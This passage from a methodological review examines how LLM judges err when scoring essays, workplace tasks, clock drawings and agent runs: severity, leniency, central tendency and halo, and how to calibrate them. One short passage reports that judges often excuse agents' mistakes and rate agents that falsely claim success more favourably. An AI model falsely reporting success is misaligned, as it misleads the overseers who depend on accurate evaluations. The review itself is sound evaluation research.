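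The scale itself can also raise average scores. Saal and colleagues describe a scale with four negative anchors and only one positive one, where any decent performance has to be rated near the top. The high scores then come from the scale's design, and a stricter grader wouldn't fix them.

### Order and level

Correlations with reference scores don't reveal leniency or severity either, because they ignore how high the scores are overall. Lyu and Thompson illustrate this with five AI-drafted case summaries. On a nine-point scale, a worker with paralegal experience gives them 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, while a judge gives them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The judge scores every summary four points lower, so the two sets of scores correlate perfectly. But if a summary needs a 7 to be acceptable, the worker accepts three of the five and the judge accepts none.

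Lyu and Thompson found errors of this kind throughout their comparison of LLM judges with workers. The workers' ratings came from a survey of US workers, recruited through an online panel, who said they had experience in the relevant occupation. The comparison used 4,501 of these ratings and 33 judge configurations, each combining a model with a way of using it.

The configurations could rank responses, but not very well. Given two responses to the same task, the median configuration agreed with the workers about which was better 63.1% of the time. A simple statistical model that used only the words in a response, and was trained on the workers' other ratings, reached 64.3%.

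Their levels were much further off. On average, 29 of the 33 configurations scored below the workers and four scored above, with a median bias of −1.18 points. Here are five of them:

| Judge | Pairs in the workers' order | Mean bias (of nine points) | Responses accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.5% | −3.23 | 3.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, fine-tuned, several responses at once | 65.8% | −0.65 | 51.0% |
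| GPT-OSS-120B | 54.5% | +0.12 | 78.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, fine-tuned, one response at a time | 59.6% | +1.21 | about 90% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.7% | +0.91 | 97.9% |
| Workers | – | – | 61.1% |

Claude Opus 4.7 and the fine-tuned Qwen model rank responses equally well when they score them one at a time, but their average scores differ by 4.4 points. The Qwen model changes from lenient to severe when it is given a worked example and then scores several responses together. Llama gives nearly every response an 8, so it accepts almost all of them and can hardly rank them.

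Workers rated most of the sampled responses acceptable in 68.7% of 307 occupations, while Opus did so in 0.3%. An economist who relied on Opus's ratings would conclude that AI can do acceptable work in almost no occupations.

It therefore makes sense to choose a judge by how accurately it estimates the quantity that people will report. Lyu and Thompson repeatedly chose a judge configuration using half of the tasks and tested it on the other half. When they chose the configuration that ordered responses best, its share of accepted responses was off by 10.5 percentage points on average. Choosing the one with the most accurate share reduced the error to 5.8 points and made ordering only slightly worse. Choosing the one with the smallest mean bias gave the largest error, 17.3 points, because this method always selected GPT-OSS-120B, whose scores bunch near the cut-off.

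Each response had only one worker rating, so any single disagreement could be the worker's mistake. Random mistakes should mostly cancel out over 4,501 ratings, and they can't explain a bias of three points. But the workers may have been too generous as a group. Lyu and Thompson treat the workers' ratings as opinions the judge should match, not as the truth, so "severe" here means harsher than these workers.

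### Twelve judges on the same essays

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compares the severity of twelve LLM judges from four providers with that of trained people. Each judge scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, on five competencies worth 200 points each. Eleven of the judges also scored four sets of English school essays, 1,400 in total, that two trained people had already scored. The provider cut off access to the twelfth judge partway through the study. Every judge scored each of its essays three times, and Sunkavalli registered the main hypotheses in advance.

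On the Portuguese essays, the judges' averages ranged from 30 points above the human scores to 189 points below, a spread of 219 on a 1,000-point scale. But their correlations with the human scores all lay between 0.47 and 0.56. The table shows five of the judges:

| Judge | Portuguese: correlation | Portuguese: bias, in points of 1,000 | English: bias, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
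| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.50 | +30 | −19.1% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 0.50 | −23 | −11.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.52 | −137 | −31.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.56 | −147 | −17.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.53 | −189 | −18.4% |

A spread of 219 points averages about 44 points per competency, and adjacent levels are 40 points apart. Two judges that look equally good by correlation can therefore differ by an average of more than one level per competency.

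The trained human raters differed far less in severity. On the English essays, the two raters' averages were 0.7–1.0% of the scale apart, while those of the harshest and most generous of the eleven judges were 15–33% apart. Eleven graders will usually have a wider range than two, but with a measure that allows for the number of graders, the judges' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much. This ratio is uncertain because two people per set give only a rough idea of how much trained raters vary.

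The Portuguese reference scores are less reliable because they come from websites that correct practice essays, and nobody recorded who gave each score. If those correctors were generous, the table overstates every judge's severity by the same amount, but the 219-point spread among the judges would not change.

A model's severity seems to depend on which essays it grades and how it is asked to score them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the harshest judge on Portuguese essays but only the sixth harshest of 11 on English ones. Llama 3.3 was the only lenient judge on Portuguese essays but was clearly severe on English ones. On the same Portuguese essays, asking for one overall score instead of five competency scores shifted some judges' severity by as much as 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores. On some sets of essays, a judge's severity also depended on how good the essay was.

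Sunkavalli repeated part of the grading with a paraphrased rubric. In Portuguese, the judges stayed in nearly the same order from harshest to most generous, with a Kendall's tau of 0.89 (1 would mean an identical order). In English, tau was only 0.56, well below the standard of 0.8 that Sunkavalli had set. With 11 judges there are 55 pairs, so about 3 pairs swapped places in Portuguese and about 12 in English. The spread in severity was more stable, at 33% of the scale with the original rubric and 26% with the paraphrase on one English set. We can therefore be fairly confident that the judges differ a lot in severity in English, but we can't be confident which one is harshest.

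### The many-facet Rasch model

In Sunkavalli's audit, every judge scored every essay, so simple averages are enough to compare their severity. Human graders usually each see a different batch of work, and a low average may then mean a harsh grader or a weak batch. Psychologists often separate the two with the many-facet Rasch model. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies it to scores for summaries, in a form that we can write as:

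log(chance of the next level up ÷ chance of this level) = θ − ρ − δ − τ

Here θ is the quality of the work, ρ is the severity of the grader, δ is how hard it is to score highly on the criterion, and τ is how hard it is to step up from this level to the next. All four are on the same scale, in units called logits.

Suppose a ledger has a quality of 2.0, the criterion has a difficulty of 0.5, and the step from level 3 to level 4 has a difficulty of 1.0. For a grader with a severity of 0, the right-hand side is 0.5, so if the grader is choosing between levels 3 and 4, the chance of a 4 is about 62%. For a grader with a severity of 1.5, the right-hand side is −1.0, and the same ledger's chance of a 4 drops to about 27%.

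Software can estimate all of these values together from the scores, but only if the batches overlap, for example because some ledgers go to two graders. The zero point is arbitrary. An analyst can set the average severity to zero to show which graders are harsher than others, or set the human reference to zero, as Sunkavalli did, to show which graders are harsher than people.

The word "severe" can mislead when a high score is bad. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies the model to ratings of hate speech, where a severe rater is less likely to call a comment hateful and is therefore lenient toward its writer. The same reversal would happen with criteria that give a higher score when an agent makes an error.

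The model also assumes that a grader is equally severe on all work. *Rating the Raters* argues that when data don't fit the model, analysts should treat the misfit as information about the raters or the items rather than adjust the model until it fits. Sunkavalli's data fitted poorly because each judge's five competency scores were too closely correlated. Sunkavalli therefore used the model only as a summary and checked that the raw averages put the judges in the same order.

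A single severity value can't describe a judge that is harsh on good work and generous on poor work. Similarly, in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) compared two versions of Google's open-weight model Gemma as judges of research proposals and found that whether the newer version was stricter depended on the quality of the proposals.

### Are LLM judges lenient?

LLM judges were mostly severe on workplace tasks and essays, contrary to the common view that they are too generous. Of Lyu and Thompson's 33 configurations, 29 were severe, as were 11 of Sunkavalli's 12 judges in Portuguese and all 11 on every English set. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* also cites earlier work in which LLMs scored essays lower than people did.

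*Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) reports an even larger gap. Seven LLM graders all gave student projects lower marks than the teaching assistants did, by 6.3 to 48.1 points out of 100. Claude Opus 5.5's marks had the highest correlation with the assistants' (0.74) but were 41.2 points lower on average. The LLM graders used a slightly different rubric and had no report from running the code, which may explain some of the difference. The assistants may also have been generous.

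The evidence that model judges are lenient is stronger when they have to decide whether an agent succeeded. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) tested how well models that read text and images judged about 1,300 agent runs on web and desktop tasks. The models tended to approve too many runs, and some flagged only about half of the failures. In their written reasoning, they often explained away the agent's mistakes.

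*Beyond Consensus* (2025) found that judges were lenient when assessing feedback on 366 faulty programs written by high-school students. They accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Agents that wrongly claim success may be especially likely to benefit from such leniency. In one test in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), judges rated runs as more failure-like when the agent admitted failure than when it falsely claimed success.

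One possible reason for the difference is that a judge deciding only whether the agent succeeded must find a fault before failing it, so any fault it misses helps the agent. A judge using a graded scale can deduct marks without identifying a specific fault. None of these studies tests this explanation directly.

A rubric's design can also produce leniency. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues, 2026) compared five LLM judges with native speakers of Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic. Four judges were lenient, by 2.0 to 6.6 percentage points, and GPT-5.4 was slightly severe, by 1.1 points. However, the experts wrote the penalty criteria after reading each response, and only for errors they had found in it. The reference verdict on those criteria is therefore always "error present", so a judge that disagrees can only raise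 the score, and it cannot penalise an error the expert missed. This method produces some of the measured leniency, and because only one expert assessed each response, nobody knows how often a second expert would also have disagreed.

Judges seem to be more generous without a rubric. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that when judges had no rubric, they gave exam answers higher scores and agreed with each other less. With a rubric, the choice of judge explained only 0.2% of the variation in scores, compared with 16.7% in Sunkavalli's audit. This near-perfect agreement came almost entirely from the official answer in the rubric, so it probably won't carry over to tasks that have no official answer.

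A grader's instructions can affect its severity as much as the choice of model. Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested 60 judge designs, all of which classified responses with 92.7% to 98.3% accuracy. But on borderline items, which they call "near-agreement", some models accepted nothing and another accepted everything. More detailed prompts made the judges stricter, especially on these items. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026), a short "strict grader" introduction made the marks from 14 of 17 open-weight models differ from the human marks by an average of at least 8 out of 35. The cause was two sentences that told the models to withhold credit, such as "never give partial credit", not the tone.

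A judge can also be lenient on one benchmark and harsh on another. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient judge on a set of chatbot conversations and one of the harshest on a second benchmark. The most capable models weren't consistently stricter. *CyclicJudge* compared each judge with the average of the judges, not with people, so its results show only relative severity.

### How one judge can be both lenient and severe

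For yes/no verdicts, part of the disagreement about leniency is simple arithmetic. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a judge by two rates: the share of good work that it accepts (sensitivity) and the share of bad work that it rejects (specificity). The share of all work that it accepts is then:

accepted = sensitivity × good + (1 − specificity) × (1 − good)

where "good" is the true share of good work. Take a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8. If 90% of an agent's work is good, the judge accepts 83% and seems severe. If only 20% of another agent's work is good, the same judge accepts 34% and seems lenient. It gets the share right only when two-thirds of the work is good. So it also makes the two agents look more alike than they are, with a gap of 49 points instead of 70.

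This helps explain an apparent exception. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes 21 automated evaluators at MagicSchool, an education company, where the main problem is false alarms. Real failures are rare in a mature product. If 10 of 10,000 replies are bad, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of the good ones raises about 100 false alarms and at most 10 correct ones, so at least nine in ten of its alarms are wrong. The same judge might look lenient on a benchmark where half the runs fail. A claim that a judge is lenient means little unless it specifies the kind of task, the instructions and the share of good work.

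### Correcting the level

The usual remedy is to have experts score a sample of the work, run the judge on the same sample, and subtract the average difference from the judge's later scores. Sunkavalli tried this on the Portuguese essays. The typical (root-mean-square) error fell from 191 points to 167 with a sample of 10 essays, and to 160 with 100. A small sample therefore provides most of the benefit. The remaining error is mostly disagreement about particular essays, which subtracting one number can't remove.

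The correction matters most near a cut-off. With a pass mark of 600 and human scores as the standard, Nova Lite, one of the harshest judges, wrongly failed 56% of all the essays and wrongly passed 1%. After correction with 100 essays, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so the share of wrong verdicts fell from 57% to 26%. These tests of remedies were not part of the registered plan.

Lyu and Thompson used a more flexible calibration, which converts each judge score to the corresponding average worker score. This reduced the mean bias to at most 0.003 points for all 32 configurations that had scored nearly every response. But the calibrated scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in individual worker ratings, so they are little help in judging whether a particular response is acceptable.

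When Lyu and Thompson applied the cut-off of 7 to the calibrated scores, the median error in the share of accepted responses was still 10.7 percentage points, down from 24.0. Calibrated scores are predictions of an average and therefore lie close together, so too few reach 7. Calibrating the probability that a worker would give at least a 7 reduced the error to 0.1 points or less. But a constant taken from the workers' own ratings, with no judge, did just as well, so the judge adds little to the sample of human ratings for someone who only wants the overall share.

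Yes/no verdicts need a different correction. Turning the formula around gives the true share of good work:

good = (accepted + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the weaker agent in the example, this is 0.14 ÷ 0.70, or 20%, which is correct. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that handle transactions, similarly argues that people should use a judge's measured miss rate to correct the reported quality, not just mention it. The method works poorly for a judge that can hardly tell good work from bad. With the rates in *Beyond Consensus*, the divisor would be about 0.21, so an error of one point in the accepted share would become an error of nearly five points in the answer. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that both rates must be the same in the expert-scored sample and the new work. A sample of mostly easy cases would break this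 condition.

### Why averaging doesn't help much

Running a judge several times and averaging the scores is easier than finding experts, but it doesn't correct for the judge's severity. In Sunkavalli's audit, differences in severity between judges made up 16.7% of the variation in scores, and differences between repeated runs made up 7.8%. Averaging three runs cuts the variation between runs to about a third of its original size.

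Nine of the twelve judges were consistent enough to reach a reliability of 0.80 with a single run, and the other three needed two. But on three of the four English sets, even the best judge's scores, averaged over repeated runs, were further from the human scores than the two trained people's scores were from each other. Similarly, Lyu and Thompson found that averaging five judgements from a Qwen model only reduced its bias from about −1.6 points to −1.54.

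Combining different models usually doesn't cancel out their harshness or leniency, because most of them err in the same direction. Lyu and Thompson's ensembles had a median bias of −1.31. Zhou, Wang and Li (2026), in *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, also found that simple ensembles did not bring scores closer to human ones on 180 student submissions. In *Beyond Consensus*, where the judges were too generous, letting a minority of judges veto a piece of feedback worked better than a majority vote. A correction based on a small expert-labelled set worked better still, with a maximum error of 1.2%, about half that of the best ensemble.

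Zhou and colleagues found that when a model graded many submissions in one conversation, its scores drifted away from the experts'. Averaging won't remove this error either. Starting a new conversation for each submission is an easy precaution.

### When the judge model changes

An offset measured for one version of a model may be wrong for the next. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer judges on the Portuguese essays:

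| Change of judge | Change in average score, in points of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five shifts were larger than chance would explain, and scores moved in both directions. A team that switched its judge from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 halfway through a project would see scores fall by 133 points even if the work stayed the same. Sunkavalli had predicted that such shifts would not affect the judges' agreement with people, but agreement changed clearly in four of the five cases. All the judges ran on one hosting platform, so some of the shifts may come from changes to the platform rather than the models.

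The remedy is to keep a fixed set of work and score it again whenever the judge changes. In Sunkavalli's simulations, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, while the 19-point shift needed about 100. Recalibrating each version on 100 human-scored essays reduced the false 133-point drop to about zero on average. Experts don't need to score anything new, because the new judge can score the set they have already scored.

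Subtracting an offset assumes that all scores have shifted by the same amount. Zhang and Yang tested this with three pairs of open-weight models that scored proposals based on machine-learning conference submissions. The newer Qwen model was more lenient than the older one by about a third of a standard deviation, and the order of the proposals stayed mostly the same. The newer Gemma model looked stricter on 48 test cases, but the difference was much smaller, and possibly zero, on a broader set. A test set of unusually good and bad work can therefore exaggerate a shift.

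With Mistral Small, the newer version gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal, so someone reading a few of them might not notice the problem. An offset could correct the average score, but the scores would still not distinguish most proposals from one another.

Zhang and Yang recommend about 200 test calls before a new judge replaces an old one. If the new judge's scores are only higher or lower overall, recalibration is enough. If it ranks the work differently, the team needs to rescore the old work with the new judge. If most of its scores are the same, the team shouldn't use it for that task. Zhang and Yang set the exact thresholds after seeing some of the data, but the rule's diagnosis also matched the results for two later pairs of models.

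## Central tendency, narrow score ranges and halo

Subtracting an offset can correct a judge's average score, but it can't spread out scores that are too close together. Halo can also make one piece of work's scores too alike, when a grader's overall impression determines the scores on separate criteria.

### Central tendency and range restriction

Saal and colleagues use "range restriction" for ratings that cluster around any point on the scale, and "central tendency" only for ratings that cluster around the midpoint because raters avoid the ends. A grader who gives nearly everything a 4 out of 5 shows range restriction but not central tendency. The grader may be lenient, or the work may deserve those scores.

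In the reviewed articles, researchers measured central tendency and narrow score ranges in several ways. Most calculated the standard deviation of the ratings, and some checked how close the average was to the midpoint of the scale. Identifying central tendency takes both measures, because the standard deviation doesn't show where the scores cluster, and an accurate grader who scores a balanced set of work will also average near the midpoint.

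Suppose three graders score ten memos from 1 to 5, and two of the memos deserve each level:

| | Memos worth 1 | Worth 2 | Worth 3 | Worth 4 | Worth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious grader | 2, 2 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Generous grader | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | 4, 4 | 4, 4 | 5, 5 |
| Erratic grader | 1, 3 | 2, 4 | 1, 5 | 2, 4 | 3, 5 |

| | Mean minus midpoint | Spread ratio | Calibration slope | Correlation |
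|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious grader | 0.0 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| Generous grader | +1.0 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| Erratic grader | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The calibration slope is the average rise in a grader's score when the reference score rises by one point. It equals the correlation multiplied by the spread ratio (the standard deviation of the grader's scores divided by that of the reference scores). An accurate grader has a slope of 1.

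The cautious grader shows central tendency. Its scores average at the midpoint, vary little and include no 1s or 5s. The generous grader's scores are the cautious grader's raised by one level, so they show only range restriction. The erratic grader shows neither pattern. It gives as many 1s and 5s as the reference does, but often to the wrong memos.

### Regression to the mean

Many studies test for central tendency by grouping work by its human score and averaging the judge's scores in each group. A judge that scores the weakest group too high and the strongest too low seems to avoid the ends of the scale. But this test can't distinguish the cautious grader from the erratic one, because both average 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4 across the five pairs of memos, from weakest to strongest.

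The erratic grader's averages are an example of regression to the mean. When two sets of scores correlate imperfectly, work that is extreme on one is usually less extreme on the other. If the spreads are equal, the expected distance from the mean on the second set is the distance on the first multiplied by the correlation. The top fifth of a bell curve averages 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, so a second grader whose scores correlate with the first at 0.5 should place that work only 0.7 standard deviations above the mean. This happens even if the second grader is willing to use the ends of the scale.

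If we group the memos by the erratic grader's scores instead, the experts seem to be the ones avoiding the ends of the scale. The memos the grader scored 1 deserve 2 on average, and those it scored 5 deserve 4. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) reports this pattern in real data. When the researchers grouped chatbot answers by an LLM judge's bias score, the human scores covered a narrower range than the judge's. That alone doesn't show that people avoid extreme scores.

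The limits of the scale add to the effect. If a memo deserves the lowest score, any error can only raise its score towards the middle. Someone who guessed at random would also overrate the worst work and underrate the best.

The spread of the judge's scores and its use of the end levels are better evidence of central tendency, because regression to the mean doesn't reduce either of them. Both still need a fair comparison, because random errors make human scores more spread out. If two equally reliable human markers correlate at 0.7, scores free of random error would have only about 84% of either marker's spread. A judge with 0.83 times the spread of a human marker might therefore not be avoiding the end levels at all, but a ratio near 0.5 is harder to explain this way.

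### The clock-drawing study

The clearest test of whether LLM judges use the ends of a scale comes from medicine. In the clock-drawing test, a person draws a clock showing ten past eleven, and a clinician scores it from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). Low scores can be a sign of cognitive impairment. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet score 597 drawings from a US study of older people. The researchers picked 100 drawings for each level except 0, which had only 97, so an accurate grader would use all six levels about equally.

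The models gave too few 0s and 5s and too many 1s and 4s. GPT-5, which had the smallest average error of the four, scored 57 of the 97 drawings that deserved a 0 as 1s, and 60 of the 100 that deserved a 5 as 4s.

Some of these errors would occur even if a grader had no reluctance to give extreme scores, because a drawing worth 0 can only be scored too high. A useful baseline is Zhang and colleagues' image model, which was trained on scored drawings from the same study. It moved 25.6% of drawings towards the centre, compared with 34.0% for GPT-5, and the two models' calibration slopes differed by only 0.049. By these measures, GPT-5 is only moderately worse than a model with no consistent pull towards the middle. The shortage of 0s and 5s is stronger evidence of central tendency, because the set contained equal numbers of drawings at nearly every level.

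Reluctance to give the top score may not fully explain the shortage of 5s. GPT-5 gave a 5 to 26 drawings that clinicians scored 4, but to only 22 that they scored 5. Zhang and colleagues argue that the model can use the top score but withholds it when a drawing deserves it. If reluctance were the only cause, however, its few 5s would have gone to the best drawings. GPT-5 may instead set the boundary between 4 and 5 in a different place from the clinicians, or fail to distinguish the two scores.

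The rubric described all six levels, including both ends, so missing text was not the cause. The researchers also tried adding 30 scored drawings to the instructions, five for each level:

| GPT-5's instructions | Average error | Correct on drawings worth 0 | Correct on drawings worth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric only | 0.67 | 35% | 22% |
| Rubric and 30 scored drawings | 0.56 | 41% | 52% |
| Rubric without medical terms | 0.82 | 37% | 5% |

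The examples helped a lot at the top of the scale but only a little at the bottom, and nearly half of the best drawings still scored below 5. The version without medical terms tested whether the models were being cautious about anything that resembled a diagnosis. Removing the terms made the scores worse, so caution seems an unlikely explanation. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may have passed on people's dislike of extreme ratings, but they did not test this.

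GPT-5's scores on a separate set of drawings from Thailand showed the same pattern. The most common errors, scoring a 0 as a 1 or a 5 as a 4, don't change the screening result, because the study treats any score of 3 or below as a sign of impairment. They would matter more to a doctor tracking a patient's decline.

### Essays and undergraduate assignments

*Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* provides good evidence that models use a narrow range of marks. Three models marked 761 psychology assignments from three UK universities, and the researchers kept 608 of them for the final test. Every model's marks varied less than the human marks at every university, with spread ratios from 0.46 (Gemini 3 Flash at Cambridge) to 0.83 (Claude Opus 4.6 at Nottingham). Inconsistent human marking could account for the highest ratio but probably not for the lowest.

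The calibration slopes, at 0.25 to 0.30, reflect both the models' narrow spread of marks and their ordinary disagreement with people, so they make the narrowing look greater than it is. With slopes this low, if people marked two assignments ten points apart, the models' marks would typically differ by only about three. But the models' rank correlations with the human marks ranged from 0.34 to 0.67, so even a model with the full human spread would have had a slope well below 1. Disagreement also contributes to the errors at the ends of the range, where the models' combined marks were 11.6 points too high for assignments that people had marked below 50 and 11.9 points too low for those given a First (70 or above).

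In Sunkavalli's audit of twelve judges, the judges scored the weakest fifth of the Portuguese essays 62 points above the human scores on average, and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Sunkavalli calls these gaps upper bounds because regression to the mean inflates them.

A rough calculation suggests that the inflation is large, because imperfect correlation and general severity can explain nearly the whole pattern. The human scores had a standard deviation of about 180 points, so the strongest fifth of essays should average about 252 points above the mean. A judge with the same spread and a correlation of 0.5 with the human scores would place those essays only 126 points above its own mean, or 126 points too low. The twelve judges also scored essays 88 points too low on average. Together, these effects would produce errors of −214 points for the strongest fifth and +38 for the weakest,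 close to the −216 and +62 in the audit.

Individual judges may still score within a narrow range. We can estimate the spread of a judge's scores from its bias, correlation and typical error. Llama 3.3's estimated spread is about equal to that of the human scores, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's is about half as wide.

Each English essay had two human scores, which allowed a better check. Sunkavalli grouped the essays by one person's scores and compared the judges with the other person, whose errors did not affect the grouping. On two of the four sets, all 11 judges still became harsher relative to people as the essays got better. The pattern was absent on a third set and reversed on the fourth, a set of long narratives.

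This check removes the effect of errors in the human scores, but not of errors in the judges' own scores. The erratic grader's scores look compressed even though the reference scores in that example are perfect. The result therefore doesn't show that the judges avoid the ends of the scale. It is still useful for correcting a judge's scores, because it shows that adjusting every score by the same amount is sometimes wrong for both weak and strong work.

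### When everything gets full marks

Scores can also bunch at the top. *Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of using language models to write school lesson activities. An LLM judge scored 120 activities with a rubric worth 11 points. Every activity got 3 out of 3 both for fitting its learning objectives and for active learning. Average totals for each combination of model and method ranged only from 9.9 to 10.6.

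This is range restriction, but the judge's scores may be correct, since all the activities may have met the two criteria. Human scores are too unreliable to check this, because the 20 teachers who rated a subset of the activities agreed with one another no better than chance. The teachers' average totals for the three methods were also high and close together, from 9.05 to 10.05.

The teachers' written comments were less uniform. In them, the teachers strongly preferred the method in which several agents discussed their drafts, and praised its creativity and ready-to-use worksheets. Wang and colleagues conclude that the rubric missed qualities that teachers care about. If so, adding a criterion for whether a teacher could use the materials without editing them might help, but a judge that used a wider range of scores would not.

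A judge's scores can cluster towards both extremes of the scale rather than in the middle or at the top, as Gemini 3 Flash's did on the graded criteria in Rao and Callison-Burch's chatbot test. A team should therefore compare how often its judge and its experts use each level before trying to correct for central tendency.

### Remedies for narrow scores

Telling the judge to use more of the scale doesn't seem to work. In the study of undergraduate marking, an instruction to avoid bunching marks in the middle improved none of the three models and increased Claude's average error by 0.21 points.

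In principle, it is better to describe the end levels in observable terms. The clock rubric's top level, "accurate", leaves the judge to decide how small a flaw to ignore, and a list of what must be present would be clearer. However, there is little direct evidence that such descriptions make an LLM judge use a wider range of scores. Vera Pichardo (2026), in *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, found that everyday descriptions of behaviour beat formal survey language by 29 percentage points when matching answers to levels. But the matching was done by text-similarity software, not by a judge that reads a rubric.

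More evidence supports using scored examples. The 30 scored clock drawings cut GPT-5's average error by about a sixth. They covered every level equally, unlike the single examples in Li and colleagues' experiments, which pulled judges towards one score.

Using fewer levels can hide the problem without solving it. If the clock scale merged 0 with 1 and 4 with 5, then 145 of GPT-5's disagreements with the clinicians would disappear, but only because the scores would no longer show the distinctions it got wrong. Merging the levels is reasonable if nobody needs those distinctions.

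Another remedy uses the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible score before it picks one. Liu and colleagues (2023), whom Rao and Callison-Burch cite, had noticed that a model's scores could pile up on a single level, such as 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. They proposed averaging the levels, weighted by their probabilities. For example, suppose a judge assigns these probabilities to two memos:

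| | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Most likely score | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One memo | 10% | 60% | 30% | 4 | 4.2 |
| Another memo | 30% | 60% | 10% | 4 | 3.8 |

Averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge model gives each one, can separate answers that share the same most likely score. *TrustJudge* (2025) argues formally that reporting only the most likely score loses information, because different sets of probabilities can produce the same one. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), the weighted average was more accurate than the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons. Newer methods such as *JudgeMoE* (2026) combine the full sets of probabilities from several judges.

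The benefit varies by model. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested two models that return probabilities instead of text, using seven collections with graded criteria. For one model, the rounded average was significantly more accurate than the most likely level on four collections and never significantly worse. For the other, it was better on two collections and worse on two.

Averaging also can't widen the range of scores. A judge that assigns a 70% probability to a 5 and 30% to a 4 gives 4.7, and its average reaches an end of the scale only when it assigns that score a probability of 100%. Averaging helps separate work that would otherwise tie, but it doesn't correct a judge's tendency to avoid the ends of the scale.

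Combining several models has the same limitation, and the models often make the same mistakes. In the undergraduate marking study, all three erred in the same direction on 63.4% of assignments, compared with the 18.8% expected if their errors were independent. Averaging their marks did not remove the compression.

### Stretching the scores

Recalibration can restore the spread by scaling up each score's distance from the average. This works well for the cautious grader because that grader puts the memos in nearly the right order. Matching its spread to that of the reference scores cuts its average error from 0.8 to 0.5 levels.

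Stretching a model's marks away from their average also magnifies its mistakes. Suppose the average is 61 and the model gives 64 to an assignment worth 61. Doubling the distance from the average turns 64 into 67, so the error grows from 3 points to 6.

Whether stretching the scores reduces error depends on how well the grader orders the work. The stretching factor that minimises squared error is the correlation divided by the spread ratio. It is 2.0 for the cautious grader but 0.4 for the erratic one, whose scores should move closer together. If the correlation and the spread ratio are about equal, the factor is close to 1 and stretching will add more error than it removes.

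This probably explains what happened with the undergraduate assignments, where matching the human spread meant stretching the models' combined marks by factors of 1.4 to 2.1. The figures for Claude show the trade-off:

| Correction to Claude's marks | Average error, in points | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.39 | 0.39 |
| Add 3.9 points | 6.71 | 0.46 |
| Match the human average and spread | 7.58 | 0.49 |

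Stretching the scores improved weighted kappa, which partly depends on how well the spread of a grader's scores matches the reference, but it eliminated the reduction in average error. A gain in kappa after calibration, like the large one in the RULERS tests, therefore doesn't necessarily mean that individual scores are closer to the human ones.

The essay audit supports the same conclusion. Rescaling the scores as well as subtracting an offset reduced the typical error only from 160 points to 154, which is too small a difference to be sure of. Matching the judge's scores to the whole human distribution gave a larger error, 178, probably because the method fitted quirks of the sample. Subtracting an offset is the safer default for individual scores, but rescaling makes more sense when the aim is to reproduce the overall distribution.

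### Halo

The psychologist Edward Thorndike studied halo in 1920, in raters who tended to see others as generally good or generally inferior. In the ledger task, halo would mean that B's polished memo also raises B's score for errors corrected, even though that criterion has nothing to do with the writing.

Saal and colleagues found four ways of measuring halo in the literature. As with leniency, the choice decided which of the police sergeants' two forms looked better. One was an ordinary graphic scale and the other a "mixed standard" scale, which shuffles descriptions of good, average and poor performance:

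| Measure | Sign of halo | Format with less halo |
|---|---|---|
| Correlations between criteria | High correlations | Graphic |
| Principal-component analysis, which looks for common factors behind the scores | One factor explains most of the variation | No difference |
| Spread of one rater's scores for one person | Similar scores on every criterion | Mixed standard |
| Interaction between rater and person | Some raters favour or mark down particular people | Mixed standard |

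None of these measures shows on its own that a grader is wrong, because good qualities often occur together. If two qualities truly correlate at 0.6 across agents, an accurate grader's scores should also correlate at about 0.6, and a correlation of 0.2 would be too low. A grader who gives one output a 4 on every criterion may have found an output that is good in every way.

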